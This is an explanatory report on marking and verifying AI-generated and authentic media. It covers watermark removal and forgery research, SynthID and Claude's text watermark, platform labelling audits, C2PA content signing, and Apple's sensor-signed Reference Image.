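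The researchers then applied three tests to the same pictures: the watermark had to be gone, the picture had to stay close to the original, and the detector had to miss it. One of the 750 outputs from five attacks passed all three. The researchers also ruled out some mundane explanations. Detection hardly changed after they eliminated differences in file format and size, and similar light processing without watermark removal set off the detectors in only 0.4% to 4% of cases.

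This only partly restores detection. Each detector was trained on thousands of examples of the attack it was meant to detect, and the experiments don't show that it would detect a new one. JPEG compression, which is routine when people share pictures, also weakens the trace. When the researchers recompressed UnMarker's outputs at a moderate level, the share detected at a very strict false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 98% to 28%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share detected was 93% after moderate compression and about 75% after stronger compression.

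False alarms are again a problem when the target is rare. If 1 in 1,000 uploads to a platform has gone through a removal tool, only about 9% of the alarms from a detector this good will be right. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend treating the scores as a screening signal. Even a correct alarm wouldn't prove that AI made the picture, because people can run a removal tool on a photograph. And if an ordinary edit such as cropping destroys a mark, the trace it leaves isn't evidence of intent, since honest users crop pictures too.

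Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that an attack could remove a watermark without leaving a trace, in an idealised model where the attacker can replace the part of the picture that carries the mark with fresh detail of exactly the kind a clean picture would have. Nobody knows how to do this for a real image generator. When the researchers tried to steer an existing attack towards it, 26 of 30 outputs lost the mark, and the removal detector caught all 26. The other four got past the detector, but their marks were still readable. For now, a forensic laboratory with a good copy of the file and examples from the common removal tools has a decent chance of spotting removal, while a fact-checker looking at a much-reposted copy has a worse one.

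### Google's SynthID

SynthID is the most important test of whether these laboratory results apply to watermarks in everyday use. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of systems that mark images, video, audio and text, with marks designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, users can check a file by uploading it in Gemini, Search or Chrome. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google released the checking service worldwide in October 2026 and said it would soon work on output from Apple's models.

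In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and to be able to remove its watermarks from AI images and insert them into other pictures. Google said the claim was untrue. Weatherbed, in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answered "Kind of, but not really." The claim about insertion is more serious than the one about removal, for reasons given below, but the developer's announcement and Google's denial are both weak evidence about whether it is true.

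In an independent test of watermark removal, Cao and colleagues made 20 images with Imagen 3, an earlier Google model, applied nine attacks to each and asked Gemini whether the watermark was still there. Eight of the attacks, including UnMarker and MarkNull, succeeded on all 20 images, and the ninth failed on all of them. Twenty images is a small sample, but an attack would be unlikely to succeed on every one if its true success rate were below about 86%.

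Using Gemini as the reader may have affected the results. Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user checked several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the first file's result for every later upload. Google said on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault. If Cao and colleagues checked each batch of images in a single chat while the fault was present, it could have produced the all-or-nothing pattern they report. This is speculation, and the result is believable anyway because several of these attacks also succeeded on other schemes. Someone should repeat the test with more images, a current model and a separate chat for each file.

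Journalists have judged SynthID more favorably, as in Ars Technica's article on the image watermark, *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). Their disagreement with researchers is smaller than it looks, because a watermark can be hard for an ordinary user to break and still fail against a research group with its own software and graphics processors.

In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one of the scores the text version of SynthID uses to detect a watermark has an inherent weakness. They also report an attack that breaks the system without access to its internals. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged in its description of the text watermark that SynthID "isn’t a silver bullet" for identifying AI content.

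### The Claude text watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with European marking rules. The method is a version of Google's text watermark, and Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It's unclear whether the weakness that Omidi and colleagues found affects Anthropic's version, since that depends on how Anthropic scores a text.

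Anthropic acknowledges the mark's limits, most of which follow from the counting argument. The mark is weak in short passages. It is sparse in factual ones, because after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" there is only one right next word. Code carries less of the mark than prose because it usually has to be exact. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, nearly all the words are still the person's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. But a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a human wrote the original. Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

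A positive reading means that Claude probably helped produce the text, but it falls well short of showing that Claude wrote it. A negative reading shows even less. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and mixing with other writing among the reasons Claude's text may carry no detectable mark. The mark also contains nothing that identifies the user, so it can't help a court or a school find out who asked for the text.

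Removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's Claude update. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported new web services, existing businesses that help people evade AI detection, and a project on the code-sharing site GitHub with more than 4,500 stars, which users give to projects they like. Less than a week later, one tool had passed 14,000 stars, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

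Stars measure demand, and there was very little evidence that the tools worked. Many of them delete hidden characters or information attached to a file. Anthropic's mark uses no hidden characters, since it consists entirely of word choices, so these tools were cleaning out something that wasn't there. One developer admitted that the part of the tool meant to rewrite text did not work yet. Nor could anyone check the claims, because Anthropic had not released a way to read the mark. (SC Media adds that people who install such software in a hurry are taking a security risk of their own.)

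*几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) reports that cheap tools got AI-generated pictures past social media platforms' labelling. Reporters from the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms, which labelled them as AI-made within ten minutes. The reporters then processed the same pictures with tools of a kind that sells for 1 to 10 yuan and posted them again, and the labels disappeared. Within days the fake jewellery brand had followers, and somebody asked how to buy the earrings.

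An expert interviewed for the article said that these tools leave a true hidden watermark untouched. The tools still worked because the platforms rely mainly on information attached to the file. Examining the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow, so the platforms don't do it, and even a robust watermark has no effect if a platform doesn't check for it.

### Forgery

Watermark forgery, which means adding a mark to content it does not belong on, is less well studied than removal and may do more harm. Removal only produces a negative reading, which careful fact-checkers already treat as weak evidence, while forgery undermines the positive reading, the one result they rely on. Forgery also gives technical support to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. For example, someone who appears in a genuine recording of a bribe could have a forged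 mark added to a copy, then cite a respected company's own tool as proof that the recording is fake.

Even rare forgery can greatly raise error rates. The toy reader wrongly flags 1 in 25,000 unmarked texts. If a similar reader existed for video, and forgers marked 1 in 100 of the genuine videos that powerful people want to discredit, its false positive rate for those videos would be at least 1%, which is 250 times higher. A stricter threshold would not lower that rate, because forgers design the marks to pass the test.

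Bulychev and colleagues found that when they added a new watermark over an existing one, they could read the new mark's message perfectly or nearly so. Whoever marks a picture last can therefore plausibly claim to have made it, or at least cast doubt on the original owner's claim. But the researchers used watermarking tools that anyone can run, with messages they chose themselves. Putting Google's mark on a photograph without Google's software is harder, and apart from the disputed claim of April 2026, there is little public evidence that anyone can do it.

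Honest use of AI can mislead people in a similar way. Google's service checks for content that its AI generated or edited, so a genuine photograph may carry a genuine watermark because the photographer used an AI tool to repair a scratch. A fact-checker who gets a positive result still has to find out what the AI changed or generated. An earlier copy without the watermark would show this and would also expose many forgeries, but a secretly filmed video like the one in Cyprus may have no earlier copy that anyone is willing to hand over.

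### Who should be able to read the marks

A watermark reader is more useful to honest people when more of them can use it, but it also helps attackers. They can keep altering a file until the reader stops finding the mark, or check that a forged mark will be accepted. Cao and colleagues did not need a reader to attack SynthID, but they could confirm that the attack had worked because Google lets the public ask Gemini whether a file carries the mark.

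Google and Anthropic have made different choices here. Google opened its checking service to everyone. Anthropic's reader for text was still in private preview in early December 2026. According to Anthropic, access is open to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, along with some businesses that have to check marks on their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. (Its tool for checking the signed records that Claude attaches to files is already free to all.)

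Sellers of tools for removing the watermark from Claude's text couldn't show that their products worked, partly because access to the watermark detector is restricted. A student who buys one can't be sure it will work. The restriction also prevents a newspaper's readers from checking a suspicious article themselves and makes it harder for outsiders to judge the watermark. Anthropic's description gives no figures for how often the detector misses a watermark or reports one in human text. Until more researchers get access, the public must rely mostly on the company's word for how well it performs.

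A company can compromise by limiting the number of checks, or by answering yes or no instead of giving a score, since an attacker can use a score to see whether each change is helping. These measures slow an attacker down but would not stop attacks that need no watermark reader, which include every one in the table above. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for protecting against forgery and frustrating casual users than for stopping skilled removal.

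### What marks still achieve

Most people who post AI content don't try to hide a watermark, and many don't know it is there. In July 2026 a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated amid intense speculation about his health. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them across several platforms. In controlled tests by Cao and colleagues, average bit accuracy stayed above 90% after ordinary changes such as blurring, JPEG compression and brightness or contrast adjustments, although one older scheme fell close to chance when they added noise.

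Watermarks also make evasion harder, but removing them is getting faster. UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, or about 120 images a day. A faster version of MarkNull took half a second, or about 170,000 a day. Once such software is easy to obtain, computing time will hardly deter anyone. People will still have to learn that a mark exists, find a tool that removes it, and accept the risk that the tool does nothing or leaves a trace. Those obstacles will probably stop a bored teenager or a careless campaign volunteer, but are very unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

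## How signing authentic content works

A newspaper that signs its photographs under the C2PA standard doesn't depend on anyone marking or catching fakes. Suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. An editor crops the picture, the newspaper publishes it online, and a reader who suspects it was made with AI decides to check it.

C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its specification in January, and version 2.4 was out by late April. Recent versions use the same basic manifest structure.

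### Capture and the first manifest

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera's software writes a list of assertions, which are statements about the picture. They may include the camera model, the date, and the fact that a camera captured the scene. Mistakes at this stage produce no error message. For example, if the camera's clock is a day slow, the recorded date will be wrong, but every later check will still succeed.

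The software then computes an exact hash of the image file and records it in another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the manifest to one particular file. The hash has to leave out the part of the file where the manifest will go, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.

Next, the software lists the assertions and their hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the camera's private key. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the assertions, claim and signature together the manifest. One signature protects all of it and the image, because the signature covers the claim, the claim covers the assertions, and one assertion covers the image. If the camera has no working key, the picture has no manifest.

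The last step is a timestamp. The software sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. Certificates expire, so a reader who checks the photograph in 2035 needs to know that the camera signed it while the certificate was still valid. The timestamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time, but not when the flood happened. If the camera was offline and nobody added a timestamp later, the check will fail once the certificate expires.

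### The crop

The editor opens the photograph in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program checks the first manifest, stores the result, and keeps the manifest as a record of the original photograph, which C2PA calls an ingredient. When the editor crops the picture and exports it, the program creates a second manifest containing an assertion that the picture was cropped, a hash of the cropped image, and a pointer to the first manifest. The program signs the second manifest with its own key, not the camera's.

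C2PA recommends making a manifest at significant events, such as an export, rather than after every adjustment, because signing takes time and extra manifests make checking harder. If the editor only adds a copyright notice without changing the image, the program can write an "update" manifest, which doesn't need a new hash of the image.

An editing program that doesn't support the standard may drop the manifest, or copy it into the new file with a hash that no longer matches. A developer who looks only at new errors could also overlook a camera manifest that was already broken when the editor opened the file. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, a guide from an Adobe-led group that publishes free tools for the standard, the tools report only the errors that an ingredient's stored result doesn't already contain.

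After the crop, the reader can check only the second hash against the picture, because the file no longer contains the uncropped image. This hash is in the latest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest. The reader can still confirm that the camera signed the first manifest, but has to rely on the editing program's record that the editor only cropped the picture. If the newspaper keeps the original file, an investigator can check the first hash against it and compare the two pictures by eye.

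### The reader's check

To pass the check, the photograph has to reach the reader exactly as the editing program signed it. News websites often make smaller copies of each picture for phones, and the hash won't match these copies unless the resizing software signs another manifest. If the newspaper serves the signed file, the reader's software tests the hashes and the signature, then checks whether C2PA's trust list includes the authority that issued the certificate.

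The Docs.rs documentation for *c2pa 0.80.2*, a free library for checking signed content, lists three possible results. "Invalid" means the manifest is malformed or a hash or signature failed. "Valid" means the hashes and signature are correct, and "Trusted" means the certificate also traces back to an authority on the trust list.

| What somebody does to the signed photograph | What the software finds | Result |
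|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything matches, and the authority is on the trust list | Trusted |
| Changes one pixel | The signature is correct, but the image no longer matches its hash | Invalid |
| Rewrites the date | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim | Invalid |
| Rewrites the date and the hash in the claim | The signature no longer matches the claim | Invalid |
| Rewrites everything and signs with a home-made certificate | Everything matches, but no recognised authority issued the certificate | Valid |
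| Deletes the manifest | There is nothing to check | None |

A "valid" result is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone can produce one with free software. An untrusted certificate doesn't prove forgery, though, since some belong to legitimate companies that are not yet on the trust list.

SHA-256, a common exact hash, produces a very different code if even a single pixel changes. Similarly, it turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words usually differ by only one bit when stored on a computer. The reader's software can therefore tell that the file has changed, but not where or by how much. It reports the same error whether a forger adds a body to the flooded street or a website saves the picture at slightly lower quality.

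Harmless changes are probably the usual reason signed images fail validation. *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey by the news media standards body IPTC (International Press Telecommunications Council), found 15 images with manifests in its crawls up to July 2026. Thirteen passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a content delivery network, the service that sends copies to readers, re-encodes the file.

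### Unchanged is not the same as true

A "Trusted" result for the flood photograph means that the file has not changed since the editing program signed it, and that a recognised authority issued the certificate. The certificate usually names the company that makes the program or camera. It names the newspaper only if the newspaper also signs the picture, so the software company's name is not an editorial endorsement.

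The result doesn't show that the street was flooded on the date given, or even that the picture is a photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest can credit an AI image to a human and still pass every cryptographic test. Someone might also photograph a screen with a signing camera, or sign with a stolen key. Young and colleagues note that a viewer's trust in the content depends on how far they trust whoever signed it.

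Some critics doubt that the C2PA standard can reliably show even that a file is unchanged. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which covers versions 2.2 to 2.4, argues that checking software doesn't have to find out whether an authority has revoked a certificate, that attackers can replace timestamps, and that the hash leaves out parts of the file. It concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

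The revocation problem seems the most serious of these for a newspaper. Software that never looks up revocations will keep accepting signatures made with a stolen key, even after the authority revokes the key's certificate. But C2PA could fix this by making the lookup compulsory, and a court or fact-checker can already do it separately. The advice against any use in journalism is therefore probably too strong for an investigator who runs these extra checks, though it is more reasonable for a reader who only sees an icon next to a picture.

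### Conformance and security levels

C2PA (2025) sets requirements for the files and for the tools that write and read them, but it leaves the implementation to companies and can't make them do it properly. In 2025 C2PA launched a conformance programme to assess the products themselves. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement and submits evidence about how the product generates keys, stores them and resists misuse. C2PA lists approved products publicly, and only these can get certificates from the authorities on C2PA's trust list. Each authority sets its own fees.

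The programme has two assurance levels, which indicate how confident a viewer can be that a product signs only what its maker intended. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com, describes level 1 as more flexible and level 2 as requiring stricter controls, including hardware protection. This usually means a chip that uses the signing key without letting ordinary software read it. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

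The certificate contains the level, so a checker can read it along with the signature. A device may get a lower level than the highest C2PA has approved for its model.

Young and colleagues explain that Android and iOS can detect when an owner has taken full control of a phone, and can report cryptographically whether the expected signing software is running unmodified. On most personal computers, however, the owner can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes manifests. If the flood photograph were taken on a well-protected camera and cropped on a much less protected laptop, the reader would depend on the laptop for the description of the crop. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how to show the levels to viewers, so strong and weak signatures could look the same on screen.

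### Recovering a stripped manifest

The newspaper can prepare for the loss of its manifest by hiding a watermark in the photograph before signing it. The watermark carries an identifying number, and the newspaper stores a copy of the manifest in a database under the same number. Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) presented this use of watermarks to web developers in *Content Credentials & the C2PA*. If the manifest later disappears, the reader's software reads the number from the photograph, fetches the stored manifest and checks the file against the manifest's hash.

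A fingerprint can do the same job as a watermark without changing the picture. It is less precise than a number in a watermark because pictures can match by accident, and an attacker can sometimes create a false match deliberately. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings. *Authenticated Contradictions* notes that re-encoding leads people to use soft bindings in practice, and that the C2PA specification acknowledges this kind of attack.

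A recovered manifest proves less if the image data has also changed. If a website removed the manifest but left the image data alone, the hash still matches and the reader has the same proof as before. If the website also compressed the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the reader knows only that the newspaper signed a picture like this one. A fact-checker can compare it with the newspaper's copy, which may settle the matter quickly, but a person has to make that judgement.

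Attacks that remove watermarks from AI images could also remove this one, but they would do less harm than when a watermark is the only sign that AI made a picture. This watermark only helps people find a manifest, so removing it doesn't help a fake pass as genuine. The newspaper also still has the signed original.

Forgery is also less useful to an attacker. Someone could copy the flood photograph's hidden number onto an AI picture of a different street, and the software would fetch the newspaper's genuine manifest, but the hash in it would not match the fake. This protection works only if the checking tool tests the hash and reports the mismatch. Otherwise, the fake would appear to come from the newspaper.

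### Microsoft's count of reliable results

Young and colleagues worked out which results a public checking tool could safely show. They assumed that a company creates and signs content on well-protected servers, adds a watermark, and stores a fingerprint, each of which links to a stored manifest. The manifest check has three possible outcomes, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. This makes 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 as possible given known attacks and errors.

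Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, and there are just two ways to reach it:

- In 16 combinations, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches. The watermark and fingerprint results then make no difference.
- In the other 4, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match.

Both routes therefore end with an exact hash. In two of the four watermark cases, the file has a manifest that doesn't match it, possibly because somebody replaced the original manifest. The watermark reveals any such replacement by leading to the original.

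Young and colleagues don't accept the fingerprint as a third route, and their reasons are not entirely convincing. In eight combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file, yet they rate these only as possible matches that need human review. An exact match should be equally strong however the software found the manifest. In some of the eight, the watermark check gives a conflicting or missing result, which is a good reason for caution, but in others the watermark reader was unavailable. Their doubts about fingerprints make much more sense when no exact match confirms the result.

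The combinations are not equally likely, so the 20 in 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match until more people use C2PA. They describe their table as illustrative and didn't measure how often any combination occurs.

Microsoft has an interest in the study's outcome because it co-founded C2PA. Andrew Jenks, who co-wrote the study, was the coalition's executive chair in October 2025, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The study counts a result as high-confidence only if it includes a C2PA hash check, so it was bound to find C2PA essential. The logic is still sound, because watermarks and fingerprints are designed to survive small changes and so can't prove that a file is unchanged. But any standard with an exact hash and a signature could fill the same role.

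The study also identifies a limit of signing that matters for news photographs. When Microsoft's own servers both generate and sign an image, the company can vouch for the manifest's accuracy. It can't do that for a conventional offline camera, where a matching hash shows only that the file and its assertions haven't changed since they were signed.

### Who signs content now

C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure measures interest better than use, because an organisation can run a live application and sign very little content.

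*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to include C2PA. Young and colleagues list later models including the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, the Nikon Z6 III and the Pixel 10. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that Nikon added the feature in August 2025 but suspended it after a signing vulnerability, and that all its certificates were revoked. Nikon had not restored the service by early 2026. Apple's planned iPhone feature could bring signing to far more photographers than any of these specialist cameras.

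AI companies have gone further than camera makers in some respects. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of ten popular AI tools in September 2026. Six of them (CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway) attached manifests that a public checker could verify. Meta AI, Kling and HappyHorse added only unsigned data, which anyone can edit, and Luma used only a visible watermark. Meta has been on C2PA's steering committee since 2024, so membership is a poor guide to whether a company's products sign their output.

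News websites are much further behind. IPTC analysed 6,845 images and found 15 that were signed, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. The signers were OpenAI (six images), IPTC (four), Adobe (three) and Canva (two), with no camera makers. Some of the Adobe and Canva images may have started as signed photographs, because editing programs add their own signature and IPTC counts only the latest one. Newsrooms may also have signed pictures whose manifests were later stripped by their websites.

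小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reported from a Tokyo summit on media provenance that Japanese broadcasters can't yet carry C2PA data on their broadcast signal. Version 2.3 of the specification covers live video, which should help with streams, though not with conventional television.

### What happens on social media

Most readers will see the flood photograph on social media, where it is most likely to lose its manifest. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms using their default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to click to find it.

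That was a single video, but larger tests also found that platforms missed a lot of AI content. Indicator, a publication about online deception, audited platforms in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own upload test that September and checked each post after 24 hours.

| Test | What the testers posted | Platforms | Posts labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | 8 | 1 of 8 |
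| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos | 5 | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools | 4 | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Labelling seems to be improving. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October. In September Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, the best result of the four platforms in that test, but the sample was small and the files came from a different mix of tools. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes items identified by watermarks or by the people who posted them, so it doesn't show how often TikTok read a manifest.

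Many of the failures come from companies using different signals or reading them selectively. According to IPTC's discussion of Indicator's March results, Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. In the September test, TikTok labelled none of the three files from OpenAI and Runway, although all three carried manifests and TikTok lists C2PA among its detection methods. X labelled those three files but none of the files from Adobe and CapCut. Indicator also found that the upload device could affect whether a label appeared.

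A platform can read a manifest, add its label and then discard the manifest, so better labelling doesn't mean that more manifests survive. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could of their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original provenance data, except for the marks that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. It is therefore technically possible to use a watermark to recover a manifest on these platforms, at least if the content's maker added a suitable mark and stored the manifest. TikTok consistently attached new signed data recording its own AI label, and YouTube did so for some files. This data shows later viewers what the platform concluded, but it doesn't replace the original record.

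All of these tests used AI-made content, but the flood photograph is real and needs a platform to show that a camera or newspaper signed it. Young and colleagues' comparison of displays also used an AI image. LinkedIn showed the image's credentials automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the person posting chose to disclose AI use. A photographer posting a real picture has no AI use to disclose, so a label that depends on that disclosure doesn't help.

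Photographs probably lose their manifests too, because software that strips the data from an AI video has no obvious reason to keep it on a photograph. A California law will require large platforms to keep this data where feasible from January 2027. Until platforms do so, a reader who sees the flood photograph in a feed will usually have to find the newspaper's own copy to check for a manifest, and IPTC's figures suggest that even that copy will rarely have one.

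## Signing at the camera sensor, and what a signature cannot prove

A reader who receives the flood photograph with its manifest attached still depends on what the camera's software did before signing. A sensor produces a grid of brightness readings. Software works out the colours, corrects for the lens, adjusts the tones and compresses the result. Signing cameras have generally signed the picture only after all this processing. Apple (2026), in a paper on its new camera mode, describes two ways to exploit the delay. An attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture just before signing. Either way, the camera signs a false picture that passes every later check.

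Apple was criticising its competitors, but a camera had already failed in a similar way. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that by early September Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, had shown that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. A feature for combining exposures accepted an image from another camera, and the Z6 III signed the combination as its own. The flaw was in the software that controlled what the camera signed, so Horshack did not have to break any cryptography or steal a key.

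Earlier that year, Kherraz had proposed addressing this kind of problem with a chip that signs the readings as soon as the camera has converted them into numbers. Apple put the signing into the sensor itself.

### Apple Reference Image, from factory to viewer

Apple announced Reference Image on 9 September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It is a separate camera mode that the owner has to switch on.

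Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up on the production line, and that the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the public key and records which sensor and which security chip belong to the same phone.

When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own firmware from changing the readings. It signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. A few details that can't alter the pixels, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom, come from elsewhere in the phone, so the security chip signs them separately.

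Apple dates a photograph using signed time tokens from its servers rather than the phone's clock. The phone collects a new token every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest one along with the pixels. Since nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, the photograph can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which shows that the photograph existed by then. If the two times are 14:05 and 14:21, the photographer pressed the shutter between them. A phone that was offline from 9:00 to 17:00 would produce a window of about eight hours. An ordinary C2PA timestamp gives only the later limit. Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, adds that if Apple can't verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earlier limit, because the feature did not exist before then.

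Apple calls the resulting file a secure digital negative, and it can stay on the phone indefinitely. To get a viewable picture, the photographer has to send it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed so that even it can't see the data they process. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip came from the same phone, and use a neural network to score whether the readings look physically consistent with a real sensor. They then turn the readings into a JPEG, and Apple's signing service signs it. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, which combines a conventional method with one intended to resist quantum computers.

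The photographer now has an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and a reference image to compare it with. If somebody erases a person from the ordinary photograph, that person is still visible in the reference image. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and removes it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

Apple can revoke a single reference image or all images from one sensor. To do this, it keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, but not the pictures themselves. Viewers' devices check each picture against locally stored revocation lists.

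### How it compares with C2PA

Google's Pixel 10 is the closest C2PA equivalent, since its camera app has reached the standard's higher assurance level.

| | Apple Reference Image | C2PA on the Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which photographs | Those taken in an optional mode | Every photograph from Google's camera app |
| Where signing starts | In the sensor, on raw pixels | In the camera app, with a key in protected hardware |
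| Evidence of time | An earlier and a later limit from Apple's servers | A trusted timestamp that the phone can make offline |
| Signer that viewers see | Apple, for every picture | A certificate that the phone uses once |
| Later edits | Viewers compare two pictures | Each supporting program adds a manifest |
| Where people can check it | Devices with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 | Any software that supports the standard |

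Apple's criticism applies more strongly to the Nikon than to the Pixel. Google (2025) says it has an incentive to issue certificates only to genuine copies of trusted apps, and the phone's hardware helps it confirm that a copy is genuine. An attacker would have to defeat those protections to sign a false picture, whereas Horshack only had to use an ordinary camera feature. Apple's design goes further, because even an attacker who fully controls the iPhone's operating system should not be able to change pixels that the sensor has signed. But as of early December 2026, the design has been public for less than three months, so outside researchers have had little time to attack it.

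Apple also objects that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity. That is true of some C2PA cameras but not of the Pixel, which Google says doesn't link pictures to each other or to the person who took them.

Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls Reference Image "a serious piece of engineering" and considers it the most reliable approach yet for showing that a photograph depicts what the camera captured. Gregory also praises Apple for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity and for planning how to respond when the system fails. The cryptographic checks either succeed or fail, and they don't collect a location, which might be wrong or put the photographer at risk. The neural network's score, however, is only a probability. Apple keeps the workings of that network private, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help attackers.

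Developers were more sceptical. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises objections from the forums Hacker News and Reddit: someone can photograph a screen, the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and identity checks may be the wrong use for the system. Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier made related points under Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*. One noted that Apple had simply replaced the photographer or institution as the party vouching for the picture. Another asked why Apple had not used C2PA, which would have worked with other companies' software. (In its product announcement, Apple (2026) did offer other developers a way to show reference images in their apps, but only on Apple's own systems.)

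The objection about trust in Apple seems right. A viewer can check Apple's signature on the finished picture but has to trust that Apple's servers checked the sensor's signature. Apple replies that experts can inspect the software that develops the negatives. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an analysis from before the launch of Reference Image, found this difficult. Most of the specifications were public, but Apple provided no reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and confirm that it produces the program Apple runs. Unless that has changed, inspection gives experts some assurance about the servers but does not let them verify everything themselves.

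### Photographs of screens and staged scenes

A sensor's signature shows that light reached the sensor in a certain pattern. If somebody displays an AI-made picture of a flooded street on a good screen and photographs it, the sensor records the screen accurately and signs the result. The time limits could make the deception more convincing, because a picture of an old flood would get a new, correct capture time.

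Kherraz suggests storing depth measurements with the photograph. Many phones can already measure depth with two lenses or a laser, and a flat screen gives very different measurements from a real street. Kherraz also suggests training AI models to recognise pictures of screens, prints and projections. This reintroduces detection, with its false positives and missed cases, but the task is much narrower than recognising all AI content.

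Apple's servers are a good place to run such a detector because they receive the raw readings before compression degrades them. To learn which pictures pass the detector, an attacker has to keep sending pictures from a real sensor, and Apple can revoke everything from a sensor whose pictures drift too far from what is physically expected. But Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographs of screens.

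Depth measurements and screen detectors would not reveal that a scene was staged. If an actor who resembles a minister accepts an envelope in a real office, the faces, furniture and depth are all real. Nor would these tools catch a false caption on a genuine photograph. A journalist still has to find out who was in the room and why.

### Stolen keys and faulty cameras

An attacker who controls a signing key can give a fake a valid signature without using a lens. Young and colleagues distinguish between copying a key out of a device and using it on the device. Most platforms have hardware that prevents copying, but they offer very limited protection against an unauthorised program that gets the hardware to sign something. Young and colleagues therefore want to put the software that writes the manifest into a protected area too, and warn that the data entering this area also needs protection.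 Signing in the sensor largely solves this last problem for pixels, because the sensor signs them before any other component handles them.

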